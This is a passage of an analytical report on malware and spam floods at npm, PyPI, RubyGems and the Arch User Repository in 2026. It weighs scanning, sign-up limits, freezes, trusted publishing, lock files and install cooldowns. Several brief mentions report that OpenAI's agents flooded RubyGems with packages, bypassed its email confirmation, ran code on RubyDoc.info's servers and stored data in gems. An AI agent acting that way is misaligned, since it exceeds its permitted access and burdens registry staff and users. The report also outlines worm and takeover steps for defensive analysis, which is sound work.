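An early failure suggests that the scanner has basic gaps. On 7 September, four npm packages went out with a Shai-Hulud file identical to one from an attack on 19 May, according to Corgea (2026). Any scanner could have recognised the file by its checksum. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, a security company that sells a competing service, wrote on his blog that "a file hash match is a lookup, not a hard problem", as quoted in ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. npm did not respond to ITPro before publication. These four packages don't show how often the scanner fails, because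 GitHub doesn't publish how many it stops.

### Delays, and attackers who practise

Scanning before release delays every author, though few upload malicious packages. Most wait five minutes and perhaps have to change a script that expects a new version to be available at once. Authors also can't withdraw a version during the wait. The litellm case suggests that the delay is worthwhile, since five minutes is short compared with the two and a half hours in which the bad versions spread.

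Authors whose packages npm blocks by mistake are burdened much more. GitHub sets no deadline for deciding appeals, so an author blocked on a Friday might have to wait through the weekend. OpenSourceMalware adds that the rules for security tools burden only honest people, because no attacker will file a declaration. That's true, but the declaration is meant to keep legitimate tools from being blocked, and npm bans malware whether or not its author declares it. The label is hard to remove, as the critics say, though npm's policy allows removal after a review.

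A stronger objection is that attackers can upload one variant after another until the scanner passes one. This kind of process produced the disguises that cut a model's detection rate to 24%, but the tool that made them received the model's exact score after each change, while npm's publishers learn only whether a package passed. The registry also gets a sample from each failed attempt, and the attacker may lose an account, although new ones are free. Even without scanning before release, attackers could practise by running free scanners at home or by publishing a package and seeing how long it lasted. Scanning before release gives them quicker answers but keeps their failed attempts from reaching users.

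Some malware will pass npm's scan however often npm improves its rules. OpenSourceMalware expects the scan to miss packages that start clean and add harmful code weeks later, and packages that fetch harmful code from elsewhere. It also expects a five-minute limit to rule out long sandbox runs. Scanning again after publication can catch some of these packages, which is one reason to keep later checks alongside the early one.

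### Gaps in public advisories

After a malicious package is found, other users' tools usually identify it by checking advisories, which are public database entries that name the package and the affected versions. These databases have gaps. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (October 2026) reported that advisories did not cover some of the threats in the eight-package campaign. A company that checked its software only against advisories could have installed one of these packages without warning.

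The packages probably reached far fewer than 40,000 people. Spread evenly over eight packages and more than three years, 40,000 downloads come to about 30 a week for each package, far below the 350 a week that npm attributes to bots alone. Still, even a few victims would be too many if they held valuable keys.

Advisories can also cause false alarms. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for flagging problems in a project's dependencies, stopped sending malware alerts in 2022 because companies' private packages often shared names with malicious public ones. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced in March that the alerts were back, but only for npm and for users who opt in. A private package that shares a name with malware can still trigger a false alert.

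GitHub used the Open Source Security Foundation's database of malicious packages to extend its malware advisories beyond npm. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes entries with no details, entries with no usable version number, and entries that combine several reports of the same package. Some entries are wrong and are later withdrawn. The database also contains GitHub's own npm advisories, which GitHub has to filter out to avoid reimporting them. A package may therefore appear in both databases because of a single report.

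## Do sign-up restrictions stop a flood, and what do they cost?

Scanners examine packages after upload, but registries can also act earlier by making accounts harder to open or limiting what each account may do. These restrictions have slowed floods and helped staff end them, but abuse soon returned at PyPI, RubyGems and the Arch User Repository (AUR), a public collection of software for Arch Linux.

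### Confirming an email address

The mildest check is a confirmation link emailed to each new user. It makes opening a thousand accounts laborious only if email addresses take effort to get, but programs can open mailboxes in bulk. OpenAI's agents also found a way to bypass RubyGems' confirmation step entirely.

Bots can also abuse confirmation emails by entering strangers' addresses into sign-up forms to flood their inboxes. In March 2023, PyPI's email provider suspended PyPI's account for four hours because 0.6% of its messages drew complaints, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI Emails Not Sending* (2023). During that time, PyPI could not send password resets or confirmation links.

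In 2018, PyPI's sign-up form used reCaptcha, Google's test for telling people from bots. China blocks reCaptcha, so people there could not sign up, and PyPI replaced it with a weaker test. Five years later, enough bots got past the weaker test that PyPI lost its email service. PyPI then brought back reCaptcha, which again kept people in China from signing up, and said it would look for a strong test that worked there too.

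Email confirmation also relies on an address staying with the same person. If a domain name expires, anyone can buy it, receive its mail and reset the password of an account registered with an address there. PyPI now withdraws the verified status of addresses whose domains are expiring, and did so for more than 1,800 addresses between June 2025 and the announcement of this practice, according to *PyPI Prevents Domain Resurrection Attacks*. This protects existing accounts from takeover, but new accounts are as easy to open as before.

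### Banning email domains

PyPI rejects addresses from a public list of disposable email services and from its own private list. In PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024), the administrators called these bans one of their most effective measures, with one major exception. Spammers were paying bot farms to create addresses at outlook.com and hotmail.com, which are too popular to appear on a list of disposable services. After a campaign of more than 160 projects in June 2024, PyPI stopped accepting both domains for new accounts, reasoning that Outlook did less than other big providers to prevent bulk sign-ups.

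Most honest users can easily switch to another email provider if a registry bans their domain, but someone who has used Hotmail for twenty years now needs a mailbox with another company before publishing a first package. The ban doesn't affect accounts already registered with such an address, including any that spammers opened earlier.

A year later PyPI banned sign-ups from inbox.ru, a Russian email domain, after a campaign described in its *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). Someone opened the first account on 9 June 2025, confirmed its address, set up two-factor authentication and obtained an API key. Another 46 accounts followed within three hours on 11 June, and 207 within four hours on 24 June. The accounts published 1,525 projects without any code between 26 June and 11 July, including 740 on 30 June.

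PyPI's administrators learned of the uploads on 8 July, when a user reported that an AI model had recommended a project that did not exist. By then the accounts had published all but 28 of the projects. Staff removed the projects, disabled the accounts and banned the domain. They suspected the uploads were a dry run for a later attack.

The company that owns inbox.ru then contacted PyPI. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) reports that the company's own security team had opened the accounts "to prevent possible abuse of external libraries for attacks on our systems". Presumably the team wanted to claim names before an attacker could use them to trick the company's programmers. The company apologised and dropped the practice, and PyPI lifted its ban on the domain by 25 July.

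PyPI had wanted the email provider to get better at stopping bots, but the provider itself was running them. The ban still worked because the provider wanted its customers to be able to register, which gave it a reason to talk to PyPI that a spammer buying addresses from a dozen providers doesn't have.

### Rate limits

A rate limit works only if an abuser has few accounts or network addresses. Suppose a registry allows two new accounts per address and five uploads per account each day. An attacker with 50 addresses can open 100 accounts on the first day and upload 500 packages. The next day those accounts still work, and the attacker can open 100 more.

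| Day | Accounts | Uploads that day | Total so far | Total if staff block each account after one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 400 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

With *a* addresses, *s* daily sign-ups per address and *u* daily uploads per account, the attacker can upload *a* × *s* × *u* × *d* packages on day *d*. The flood grows even though the limits are fixed, because accounts accumulate. If staff block each account after *L* days, daily uploads level off at *a* × *s* × *u* × *L*. Halving the time staff take to block a bad account therefore reduces this level as much as halving either limit, without inconveniencing honest users.

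These limits would have allowed 1,500 uploads in two days, compared with the 2,000 or so that RubyGems received in May 2026. Someone limited to two accounts per IP address would need 240 to 360 addresses to open accounts as fast as the agents did. Proxy services rent out that many, and the tea farmer known as Jack was already using a proxy in 2024.

The inbox.ru campaign would have stayed within the limit on uploads. Its 254 accounts published 1,525 projects over two weeks, averaging six each overall and fewer than three each on the busiest day. Even a limit of five projects per account in total would have allowed 1,270 of the 1,525 projects.

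Stricter limits soon affect honest people. A university class may share one network address, and at two accounts a day, 30 students following a publishing tutorial would need 15 days to sign up. At five packages per account per day, a company releasing a toolkit as 40 packages would need eight accounts or eight days. A registry can exempt established publishers, but that gives attackers more to gain from taking over those publishers' accounts.

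### Filtering traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look hostile, for example because they contain known attack code or arrive in unusually large numbers. RubyGems worked with Fastly to enable one after the May flood had stopped. This was a sensible response to the cross-site scripting attempts, because planted code often follows recognisable patterns.

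The filter is less useful against a flood of ordinary uploads because it relies on hostile requests looking different from honest ones. A script that uploads a junk gem sends much the same request as a developer who uploads a good one. Filters can still detect unusual volume from one source. Some of the agents' scripts published gems from RubyDoc.info's servers, and a volume rule might have caught those early, since a documentation site has no reason to upload hundreds of packages.

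Firewalls also block some honest users. People who use a VPN share IP addresses with strangers, and if one of them is a spammer, the firewall may block everyone who uses that address.

### Making new accounts wait

A registry can also restrict what accounts may do until they reach a certain age, which works if attackers are in a hurry. During the attack on the AUR in June 2026, users discussed this idea in a mailing-list thread that began with *Proposal* (Twoja-Stara, 2026), a request for a temporary stop to all changes. Iyán Méndez Veiga suggested requiring accounts to be 24 hours old before submitting a new package and seven days old before taking over an abandoned one. Attackers could then no longer replace a banned account within minutes.

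Méndez Veiga acknowledged that the rule wouldn't stop patient attackers or those who used somebody else's account. The inbox.ru campaign shows that attackers need little patience. A 24-hour rule would have made no difference, because the newest accounts were two days old when the uploads began. A seven-day rule would have held back the 207 accounts opened on 24 June, but 47 others were already old enough. At five uploads a day, those 47 could have published 1,175 projects by 30 June, close to the 1,202 that the campaign had actually published by then.

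Waiting periods work better against attackers who haven't prepared accounts in advance. If a ban removes all their accounts, they have to wait before uploading from new ones, which gives staff time to clean up. Honest newcomers wait a day or a week once, which is a minor inconvenience unless they have an urgent fix to publish.

### Closing sign-ups altogether

A sign-up freeze is the harshest of these measures, and registries mostly use it when staff can no longer keep up. PyPI closed registration on 20 May 2023 because the volume of malicious users and projects had "outpaced our ability to respond to it in a timely fashion", with several administrators on leave. The Stack treated the incident as a problem of overwork and quoted someone who had burnt out after two weeks of dealing with malicious packages. PyPI closed registration again at the end of December and gave the same reason.

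The dates and times below come from the registries' status notices, some of them copied by monitoring services, and from reports on the AUR.

| Registry | What it closed | Dates | Length | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | New users and new project names | 20 to 21 May 2023 | 30 hours | Another freeze seven months later |
| PyPI | New users | 27 December 2023 to 2 January 2024 | 5 days 20 hours | Another freeze 12 weeks later |
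| PyPI | New users and new project names | 28 March 2024 | 10 hours 40 minutes | The Outlook campaign 11 weeks later |
| RubyGems | New users | 12 to 16 May 2026 | 3 days 20 hours | Five more packages from OpenAI's agents after ten days |
| AUR | New users | 15 June to 13 July 2026 | 28 days | A new wave of malware after 16 days |
| AUR | Uploads by everyone except staff | Early August to 11 August 2026 | At least a week | A batch of lookalike packages in October |

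PyPI's three freezes differed in what they blocked. According to Pingoru's *Python Package Index incident* (2023), the May 2023 freeze stopped new project names as well as new users, so even someone with an older account couldn't publish a new package. Owners could still update their existing projects, so Computing's *PyPI repository restored after temporarily suspending new activity* overstated the freeze when it reported that PyPI had suspended package uploads. The December notice that Pingoru reproduces mentions only new users, so anyone who already had spare accounts could have kept publishing new packages. Stopping only new registrations on the first day of the inbox.ru uploads would have prevented none of them, because the last account was already two days old.

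PyPI was right to stop new project creation in March 2024. Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024) attributes the suspension to a malware upload campaign that was still under way. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the attackers were flooding PyPI with typosquats that stole cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and passwords. The freeze denied them the new names they needed, but it also delayed every honest developer who wanted to start a project that day.

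None of this proves that the freezes ended the attacks, because staff were also removing packages and blocking accounts, and some attackers may have stopped on their own. Later abuse doesn't prove that a freeze failed either, because the next campaign may have come from somebody else. A freeze clearly does stop the number of accounts from growing while a few tired staff deal with the existing ones.

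### Did the RubyGems freeze work?

RubyGems announced the freeze at 08:54 UTC on 12 May 2026, and by 03:17 the next morning, about 18 hours later, it reported that the malicious activity had stopped, according to the notices in IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026). In the same notice RubyGems said it had blocked the accounts responsible, which could have ended the uploads if the agents could no longer open new ones. The two measures probably worked together, since blocking accounts would have done little while a new one appeared every two or three minutes, and a freeze alone would have left hundreds of accounts able to upload.

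Sign-ups then stayed closed for three more days with no flood in progress. RubyGems had estimated two to three days for the tighter limits and the firewall, so the delay was close to what it had planned.

OpenAI's agents published 88 packages after sign-ups reopened, about 4% as many as in the May flood, and 83 of them appeared on 18 June. The drop could mean that the tighter limits worked, that the agents made fewer attempts, or both. At five uploads per account, 83 packages take only 17 accounts. It is unclear whether the agents opened new accounts, which would mean the new limits let them in, or used accounts that staff had missed, which no sign-up restriction could have stopped. Either way, the freeze ended the visible flood but did not keep the same uploaders out of the registry.

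### How attackers inherited old packages at Arch

Unlike npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the AUR mostly hosts build scripts. Each package has a script called a PKGBUILD, which tells the user's computer where to download a program and how to build and install it. Users write these scripts for software that Arch's official repositories don't carry, and Arch doesn't vouch for the scripts.

Volunteers often lose interest in their packages. Arch marks such a package as an orphan, and any registered user can adopt it and gain full control over its files. In June 2026, 13,051 of the AUR's 107,405 packages were orphans, according to Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Blocks New AUR Registrations Amid Malware Cleanup*, so about one package in eight was available to any of its 141,968 users. Adoption keeps useful packages alive and had worked reasonably well for years, although an attacker used it in 2018 to take over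 an abandoned PDF viewer.

On 11 June, attackers began to adopt orphans in bulk. They left the software itself alone but added a command to the installation scripts that fetched a malicious npm package called atomic-lockfile. After about 400 packages, they switched to Bun, an alternative to the npm program, and to two other malicious packages, js-digest and lockfile-js. SC Media's *AUR suspends new registrations as 1,500-plus malicious packages flood repository* reports that these packages installed a program that stole GitHub and npm tokens, browser sessions and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. The attackers also used a rootkit, software that hides other software from the computer's owner.

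Volunteers did much of the investigating, according to It's FOSS's *Arch Linux Pulls the Plug on New AUR Registrations After Malware Flood*. One user traced a group of bad packages to js-digest. Another searched a copy of the whole AUR for that name and found about 850 packages, a number already falling as staff cleaned up. Arch's developers soon announced that they had deleted all known malicious changes and linked to a list of more than 1,500 packages.

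Two days after the attack began, about 50 more packages turned up. This time the attackers had split the word "bun" into separate letters so that a text search would miss it. A day later Nicolas Boichat used a small AI model running on his own computer to find another batch, which was more heavily disguised. One proposal in the mailing-list thread was to hold back any change that contained a known bad command. Marcin Wieczorek replied that attackers could get round a list of such commands faster than anyone could update it, and these two batches support his point.

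Arch closed sign-ups on 15 June. FOSS Force's *New Attack Puts Arch's AUR Into Lockdown… Again* (2026) credits the freeze with bringing the situation under control, after several days when new infected packages appeared each time staff thought they had finished the clean-up. The timing supports this, since there had been three waves in four days and the clean-up succeeded soon after the freeze.

The total is a little uncertain. it-daily's *Arch Linux disables package adoption in the AUR* reports that developers removed more than 1,900 compromised packages. Part of the difference may come from a separate wave in mid-June, described in iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave*, in which somebody altered more than 70 packages to put Russian-language spam and swearing into users' settings files. These figures don't measure how many people installed an infected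 version. Many orphaned packages probably have few users, which may be why nobody was maintaining them.

### Why limits on new accounts helped less here

The limits described so far assume that a new account starts with no established packages, so an attacker has to publish many unfamiliar ones or disguise them well. On the AUR, however, an account only a few minutes old could control a package that people had installed and trusted for years. Those users would receive the malicious version as a routine update, without mistyping a name or choosing a new package. The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers' secrets* describes the underlying weakness as a repository that trusts a package's name and history more than the person who now controls it.

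Each action is therefore worth more to the attacker, but the limits still count actions the same way. *Re: Proposal* (2026), a message in the mailing-list thread, quotes a user who noticed a few accounts adopting many packages very quickly. That user suggested a rate limit, which would leave attackers limited by how fast they could open accounts. It would have slowed the first hours of the attack, but an attacker who then moved to 100 new accounts a day, with five adoptions each, could have taken over 500 packages on the first day and 1,000 on the second, which is the whole June list.

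Adoptions are also harder to spot than new packages. The AUR gained 273 new packages in the week of Linuxiac's count, so 1,500 new ones would have been more than five weeks' worth. Users updated 5,575 packages that week. The attack inflated that figure, but even without the attackers' changes, 1,500 malicious updates would equal only two or three days of normal updates.

Limiting adoption is more precise. Several users proposed that staff should approve each adoption, though Aaron Liu objected that attackers would wait for approval before adding the harmful code. A registry could also treat an adopted package as a new one and ask its existing users to accept the new maintainer before they receive an update. That would remove the inherited trust the attackers were after.

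### What happened when Arch reopened

Sign-ups resumed on 13 July. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian news site, Arch had by then made email verification compulsory. Joe Brockmeier of LWN, quoted by FOSS Force, called the changes "minor, and apparently ineffective, restrictions". The next wave began on 29 July.

Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* reports that the attackers again adopted orphaned packages and opened new accounts whenever staff banned the old ones. Verification had therefore not made accounts scarce. On 30 July Arch closed adoption but left the rest of the repository running, so maintainers could still work on their existing packages. This was better targeted than the June freeze because it closed the attackers' route without turning newcomers away.

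This was not enough, and a few days later Arch stopped uploads by everyone except its own staff. It is not entirely clear why Arch went that far. iTnews counted at least 27 affected packages on 30 July, and a Reddit user later counted more than 200, though that figure is unconfirmed. The Reddit user believed that some of the packages came through maintainers' compromised accounts. If so, neither closing adoption nor another sign-up freeze could have stopped the attack.

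By October the attackers were again uploading packages under new names. *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 13 October a user warned that one account, marchos1as, had uploaded lookalikes of yay and paru, two popular tools for installing software from the AUR. One lookalike, "yyay", ran a downloaded script with full control over the victim's computer. The warning's subject line mentioned hundreds of packages. If that is accurate, Arch still had no effective limit on uploads per account, and a simple one would have helped here because the attack relied on a single account and new names. Less than an hour after the warning, a maintainer had banned the account and deleted its uploads.

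### Who bears the cost

Most people kept out by a freeze have done nothing wrong. Anyone who wanted to contribute a first package to the AUR in the summer of 2026 had to wait up to four weeks, and some may never have come back. Spam has also made Arch's code-hosting site harder to join. Newcomers must register and then email staff to have the account approved, according to a notice shown with Arch Linux's *Release 20260405.0.511327* (2026).

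Email address checks burden people who value privacy. At least two people in the June AUR discussion wrote from what look like forwarding addresses, which pass mail on without revealing the user's real address. One supported a temporary freeze and the other proposed the rate limit, so a registry that banned such addresses would have turned away people who wanted better protection.

Restrictions can also affect established maintainers. In June, Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* had warned that users might have trouble uploading updates while staff worked on the problem. On 4 August, ViGA-FR (2026) complained in *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error* that they had been unable to upload anything for several days, and asked staff to reset the account. The server's message mentioned only "maintenance", and another maintainer wondered whether he was doing something wrong. Uploads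 worked again on 11 August. At the rate of updates in June, a week's closure would have delayed new versions of several thousand packages, and some of those versions may have fixed security flaws.

Staff removed the malicious changes by rewriting the packages' histories, which protected anyone who installed the packages afterwards. But one user pointed out in the forum thread *multiple malicious AUR updates* that people could then no longer check for themselves whether a package they had already installed was one of those affected.

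## What limits the harm once a bad package is public?

Closing sign-ups does not stop an attacker who holds a trusted publisher's key, and hours may pass before anyone catches the malicious upload. Other defences limit the harm in the meantime. Publishers can make their keys harder to steal and less useful if stolen. Users can install only versions they have already tested, stop packages from running code during installation, or wait before installing a new release.

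### A worm that needed no new accounts

On 11 and 12 May 2026, the same two days as the RubyGems flood, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through npm and PyPI. Mend.io's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* counts 403 malicious versions of 172 packages. Among the first were those of TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools for building websites. TanStack's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reproduces, and Mend's account describe these steps:

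1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, although no maintainer had accepted it.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, it loaded those files, and the attacker's code read a short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory.
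4. With that credential, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

On each computer that installed an infected package, the worm collected passwords and keys, including npm tokens. It then found every package the victim could publish, added itself to them and uploaded new versions. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* reports that the worm searched for tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. None of this required a new npm account, so a freeze on new accounts like the one RubyGems began on 12 May would not have slowed it.

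The clean-up was risky too. The malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and if the owner had cancelled the token, the malware deleted the owner's home folder. Mend therefore tells victims to disable this check before they cancel any keys.

In a later wave of the worm, attackers used a single npm token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key*. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that on 19 May npm cancelled every token that could publish without a second factor. The cancellation broke some legitimate projects' automated releases until their maintainers replaced the tokens.

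### Protecting logins and keys

RubyGems calls multi-factor login the most effective defence against account takeover, but some second factors are easier to steal than others. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a fake PyPI site that relayed victims' one-time codes to the real site before they expired. The attackers then created API tokens and uploaded two malicious releases of the num2words package. A passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, would have stopped the attack because it works only on the site it was made for. npm is phasing out one-time codes for this reason, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

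The num2words thieves needed the second factor only once, because their new tokens could upload without it. npm has been restricting such tokens in stages. Since November 2025, new tokens with publishing rights have required a second factor by default and lasted at most 90 days (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025). Publishers could still choose tokens that skipped the second factor, so that build systems could publish unattended. Until July 2026, a thief with one of these tokens could also create more tokens or add another maintainer to a package. GitHub then removed those abilities (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). A thief can still publish with such a token, but GitHub plans to end that in January 2027.

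npm also now slows down anyone who takes over an important account. Since June 2026, changing the email address on a high-impact account has made it read-only for 72 hours, according to GitHub. The attacker who took over axios in March had changed the account's email address, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* notes. If the rule had applied then, the owner would probably have had three days to get the account back before any bad version appeared.

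Publishers can also limit what a key allows. For automated releases, RubyGems recommends a key that can only upload and has an expiry date. A thief with that key couldn't add an owner or withdraw old versions. Limiting a key to one package does more against a worm, because a thief who found such a key in the 323-package wave could have infected only that package with it. The RubyGems keys exposed by the caching flaw had neither limit. But with single-package keys, a company releasing 40 packages together has to manage 40 keys, or else accept one key that works for all of them.

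### Trusted publishing

With trusted publishing, the project stores no publishing key that an attacker could steal. The publisher registers a particular build process with the registry. Whenever that process runs, the build system confirms its identity to the registry. The registry then issues a credential that expires within minutes, so someone who copies the project's files a week later won't find a working one.

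TanStack used trusted publishing, but its attacker took the credential while it was valid. The malicious versions carried genuine records of the build process that produced them. *A Difference Without a Distinction* found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher, probably including TanStack's 84. That is under 3% of the malicious versions in its census, but the low share is less reassuring because only 17.5% of the attacked packages had ever published a version through a trusted publisher or with a signed record of its origin.

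In June 2026, GitHub changed its build service to block two of the steps the TanStack attacker relied on. By default, its standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches a stranger's proposed code in the riskiest kinds of automatic run, and untrusted runs can't write to the shared cache. Staged publishing would also have helped, because the attacker had a publishing credential but no maintainer's second factor. But it is optional, and npm introduced it only in May, the month of the attack.

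Users can treat a change in publishing method as a warning sign. pnpm, an alternative to the npm program, has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding their own proof of origin. It also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had once uploaded a security fix by hand.

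### Versions that stay the same

On npm, nobody can replace the contents of a published version, so an attacker with a stolen key has to publish a new version. Each affected TanStack package gained two bad versions, but the older ones stayed clean, so the project could tell users to go back to them.

A lock file records the exact version of every dependency that a project has tested, so that later installations fetch the same ones. Bundler, the Ruby tool that manages a project's gems, also records a checksum for each gem in new lock files and rejects any gem that doesn't match. Owners of older lock files have to add the checksums with a command. Lock files protect a project only until somebody updates them. If a lock file already lists a bad version, later installations will keep fetching it, so TanStack's advisory told users to delete their lock files and reinstall.

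A PyPI release is a set of files, often one for each operating system or version of Python. Until July 2026, a publisher could add files to a release years after it came out, though nobody could alter the existing ones. Someone with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a release that users had long trusted, and a project that recorded the version number without checksums might have installed it.

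PyPI closed most of this gap in 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*). It knew of no attack that had exploited the gap, but reopened a stalled discussion of the change after the LiteLLM and Telnyx takeovers in March. Some developers objected that they added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

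A count in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that, in about a year, 1,295 projects had added files of any kind to releases more than two weeks old, or two to three new cases a day. A seven-day limit would have affected 1,611 projects. Projects can publish a new version instead, which is a small inconvenience for keeping old releases clean. An attacker can still add a file to a release less than two weeks old, so the rule may get stricter.

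### Scripts that no longer run by themselves

Version 12 of the npm program skips dependencies' install scripts by default, but developers can approve the ones a project needs. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a developer lists the packages with install scripts, approves or denies each one, and saves the choices in the project's settings file so that they also apply to colleagues and build servers. By default, npm skips any unapproved script, displays a warning, and continues the installation, according to Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026).

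The new defaults would have blocked both of the ways that Mini Shai-Hulud started on npm. Some packages used an ordinary install script. TanStack's packages listed an extra dependency that npm fetched directly from GitHub, and a script in that dependency launched the malware. Version 12 refuses dependencies from GitHub and other outside addresses unless the user allows them. However, developers who approve every script to get rid of the warnings will lose much of this protection.

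Blocking scripts would not have helped against the PyPI part of the same attack, because version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a package for using Mistral's AI models, ran its malicious code when a program loaded it.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 4.2% of 219 malicious PyPI packages attacked in this way, while 94.4% attacked during installation. These shares probably depend on which campaigns a scanner catches. For Python, Trent suggests installing only prebuilt packages, which run no code of their own during installation.

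### Waiting a few days

A cooldown helps when someone finds a bad version before the wait ends. Suppose 1,000 projects each check for updates once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, and install whatever their cooldown allows. This table shows how many install a bad version before the registry removes it.

| Registry removes the bad version after | No wait | One day | Three days | Seven days |
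|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 417 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Waiting three days before installing new versions protects users from a malicious version that is removed after 10 hours. If it isn't found for two weeks, the wait only delays when they install it by three days.

Most known takeovers resemble the first row of the table. The 41 malicious releases in *A Difference Without a Distinction* stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, since the longest known case lasted 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. In a smaller, less favourable review by William Woodruff, summarised in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks had a window of under a week.

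Both reviews cover only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about, so they over-represent the ones that ended quickly. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud passwords and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, too long for any practical cooldown to have stopped it.

Automatic update tools used to propose new versions right away. Dependabot proposed the malicious axios version to public projects within five minutes of its release, according to GitGuardian's *Renovate & Dependabot*. 895 projects upgraded to it, and 95 of the update tools' proposals were merged automatically.

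Few projects used cooldowns even once they were available. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, or 9%, had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most of their cooldown settings were for seven days. Of the 92 projects whose reasons were clear, 43 had added a cooldown solely because a security-checking tool warned them, which suggests that many developers accept one when something prompts them to.

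According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot made a three-day cooldown the default for version updates in July. Security updates are exempt, so users still get a listed fix at once, but a fix that nobody has yet reported as a security fix has to wait.

Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes. Someone who types an install command may still get a version that is minutes old, unless the package manager also delays new versions. npm, Bundler and Python's pip offer this as a setting. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it installs a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement.

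### Does somebody have to install it first?

Willison (2026) calls cooldowns, in which users wait before installing a new release, "our best defense right now", but adds that they rely on the hope that someone else will spot the problem. If everyone waited three days, no one would be harmed during that time, but the attack might also go unnoticed.

Scanners seem to find many of the malicious packages, and they don't have to wait for victims to report them. RubyGems' own systems find most of the gems it removes. Mend.io writes in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that its scanner files most of the reports of malicious gems. Mend sells that scanner, so it has an interest in the claim, but both claims can be true if Mend means reports from outside the registry. At its strictest setting, the detector built by Montaruli and colleagues found about 2.5 malicious packages a day on PyPI without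 any complaints from victims.

Scanners aren't always early, though. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports that its 219 packages had 39,420 downloads in three months, about 180 each, although bots and mirrors may account for many of them. These figures also mostly concern new malicious packages, and they don't show who first notices a takeover of a popular package. Users may matter more for detecting takeovers, especially if the malware runs only in unusual conditions. So the objection is right about some attacks, but cooldowns would still work against the many that a scanner can catch within hours.

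### Junk and stored data

None of these measures reduces junk or data-carrying uploads. People who open accounts to publish junk can set up multi-factor login, as those behind the inbox.ru campaign did, and protections against stolen keys don't affect them because they publish from their own accounts. Lock files and cooldowns protect people who install packages, but hardly anyone installs junk. An agent that stores a web page in a gem can download it again immediately, because cooldowns are optional. Blocking install scripts would not have protected RubyDoc.info, because the agents' code ran there while the site was building documentation. PyPI's rule stops people from adding data to an old release, but they can create a new one for free.

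## What do AI models and agents add to the problem?

Lock files, cooldowns and blocked scripts are designed on the assumption that a person chose the package. Increasingly an AI model chooses it, and a model may also have written it. Part of this only speeds up old problems, since people flooded npm with tea spam and published misspelled package names without needing language models. Other problems are new, because attackers can register package names that models make up, and agents install software by following instructions in files that strangers may have edited. Stores for AI models and agents also distribute harmful uploads that aren't code packages.

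### Packages that take no effort to write

Uploading was always free, but a convincing package used to take work, because somebody had to write the code, tests and documentation. *The Namespace Locusts* calls this effort the registries' "immune system" and blames language models for removing it. A RubyGems search for "mcp" returned 82 results sixteen months after the Model Context Protocol appeared, and *The Namespace Locusts* suggests that half of them are the same thin wrapper under different names. One gem, active_mcp, is a copy of its author's own gem, which he says somebody made with a language model. The copy's code repository disappeared a few weeks after the gem was published, but the gem is still on RubyGems, with 10,000 downloads.

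*The Namespace Locusts* doesn't show how many packages were written by AI. It reports that 52.8% of the packages published on crates.io in 2025 never received an update, but it gives no figure for earlier years, and a package from December 2025 had only had a few months to be updated. It also counts two million new packages on RubyGems, npm and crates.io between 2023 and April 2026, 92% of them on npm. That total includes the tea spam, which came from simple scripts. None of these figures is a count of the AI-written packages in a whole registry, which would settle the argument.

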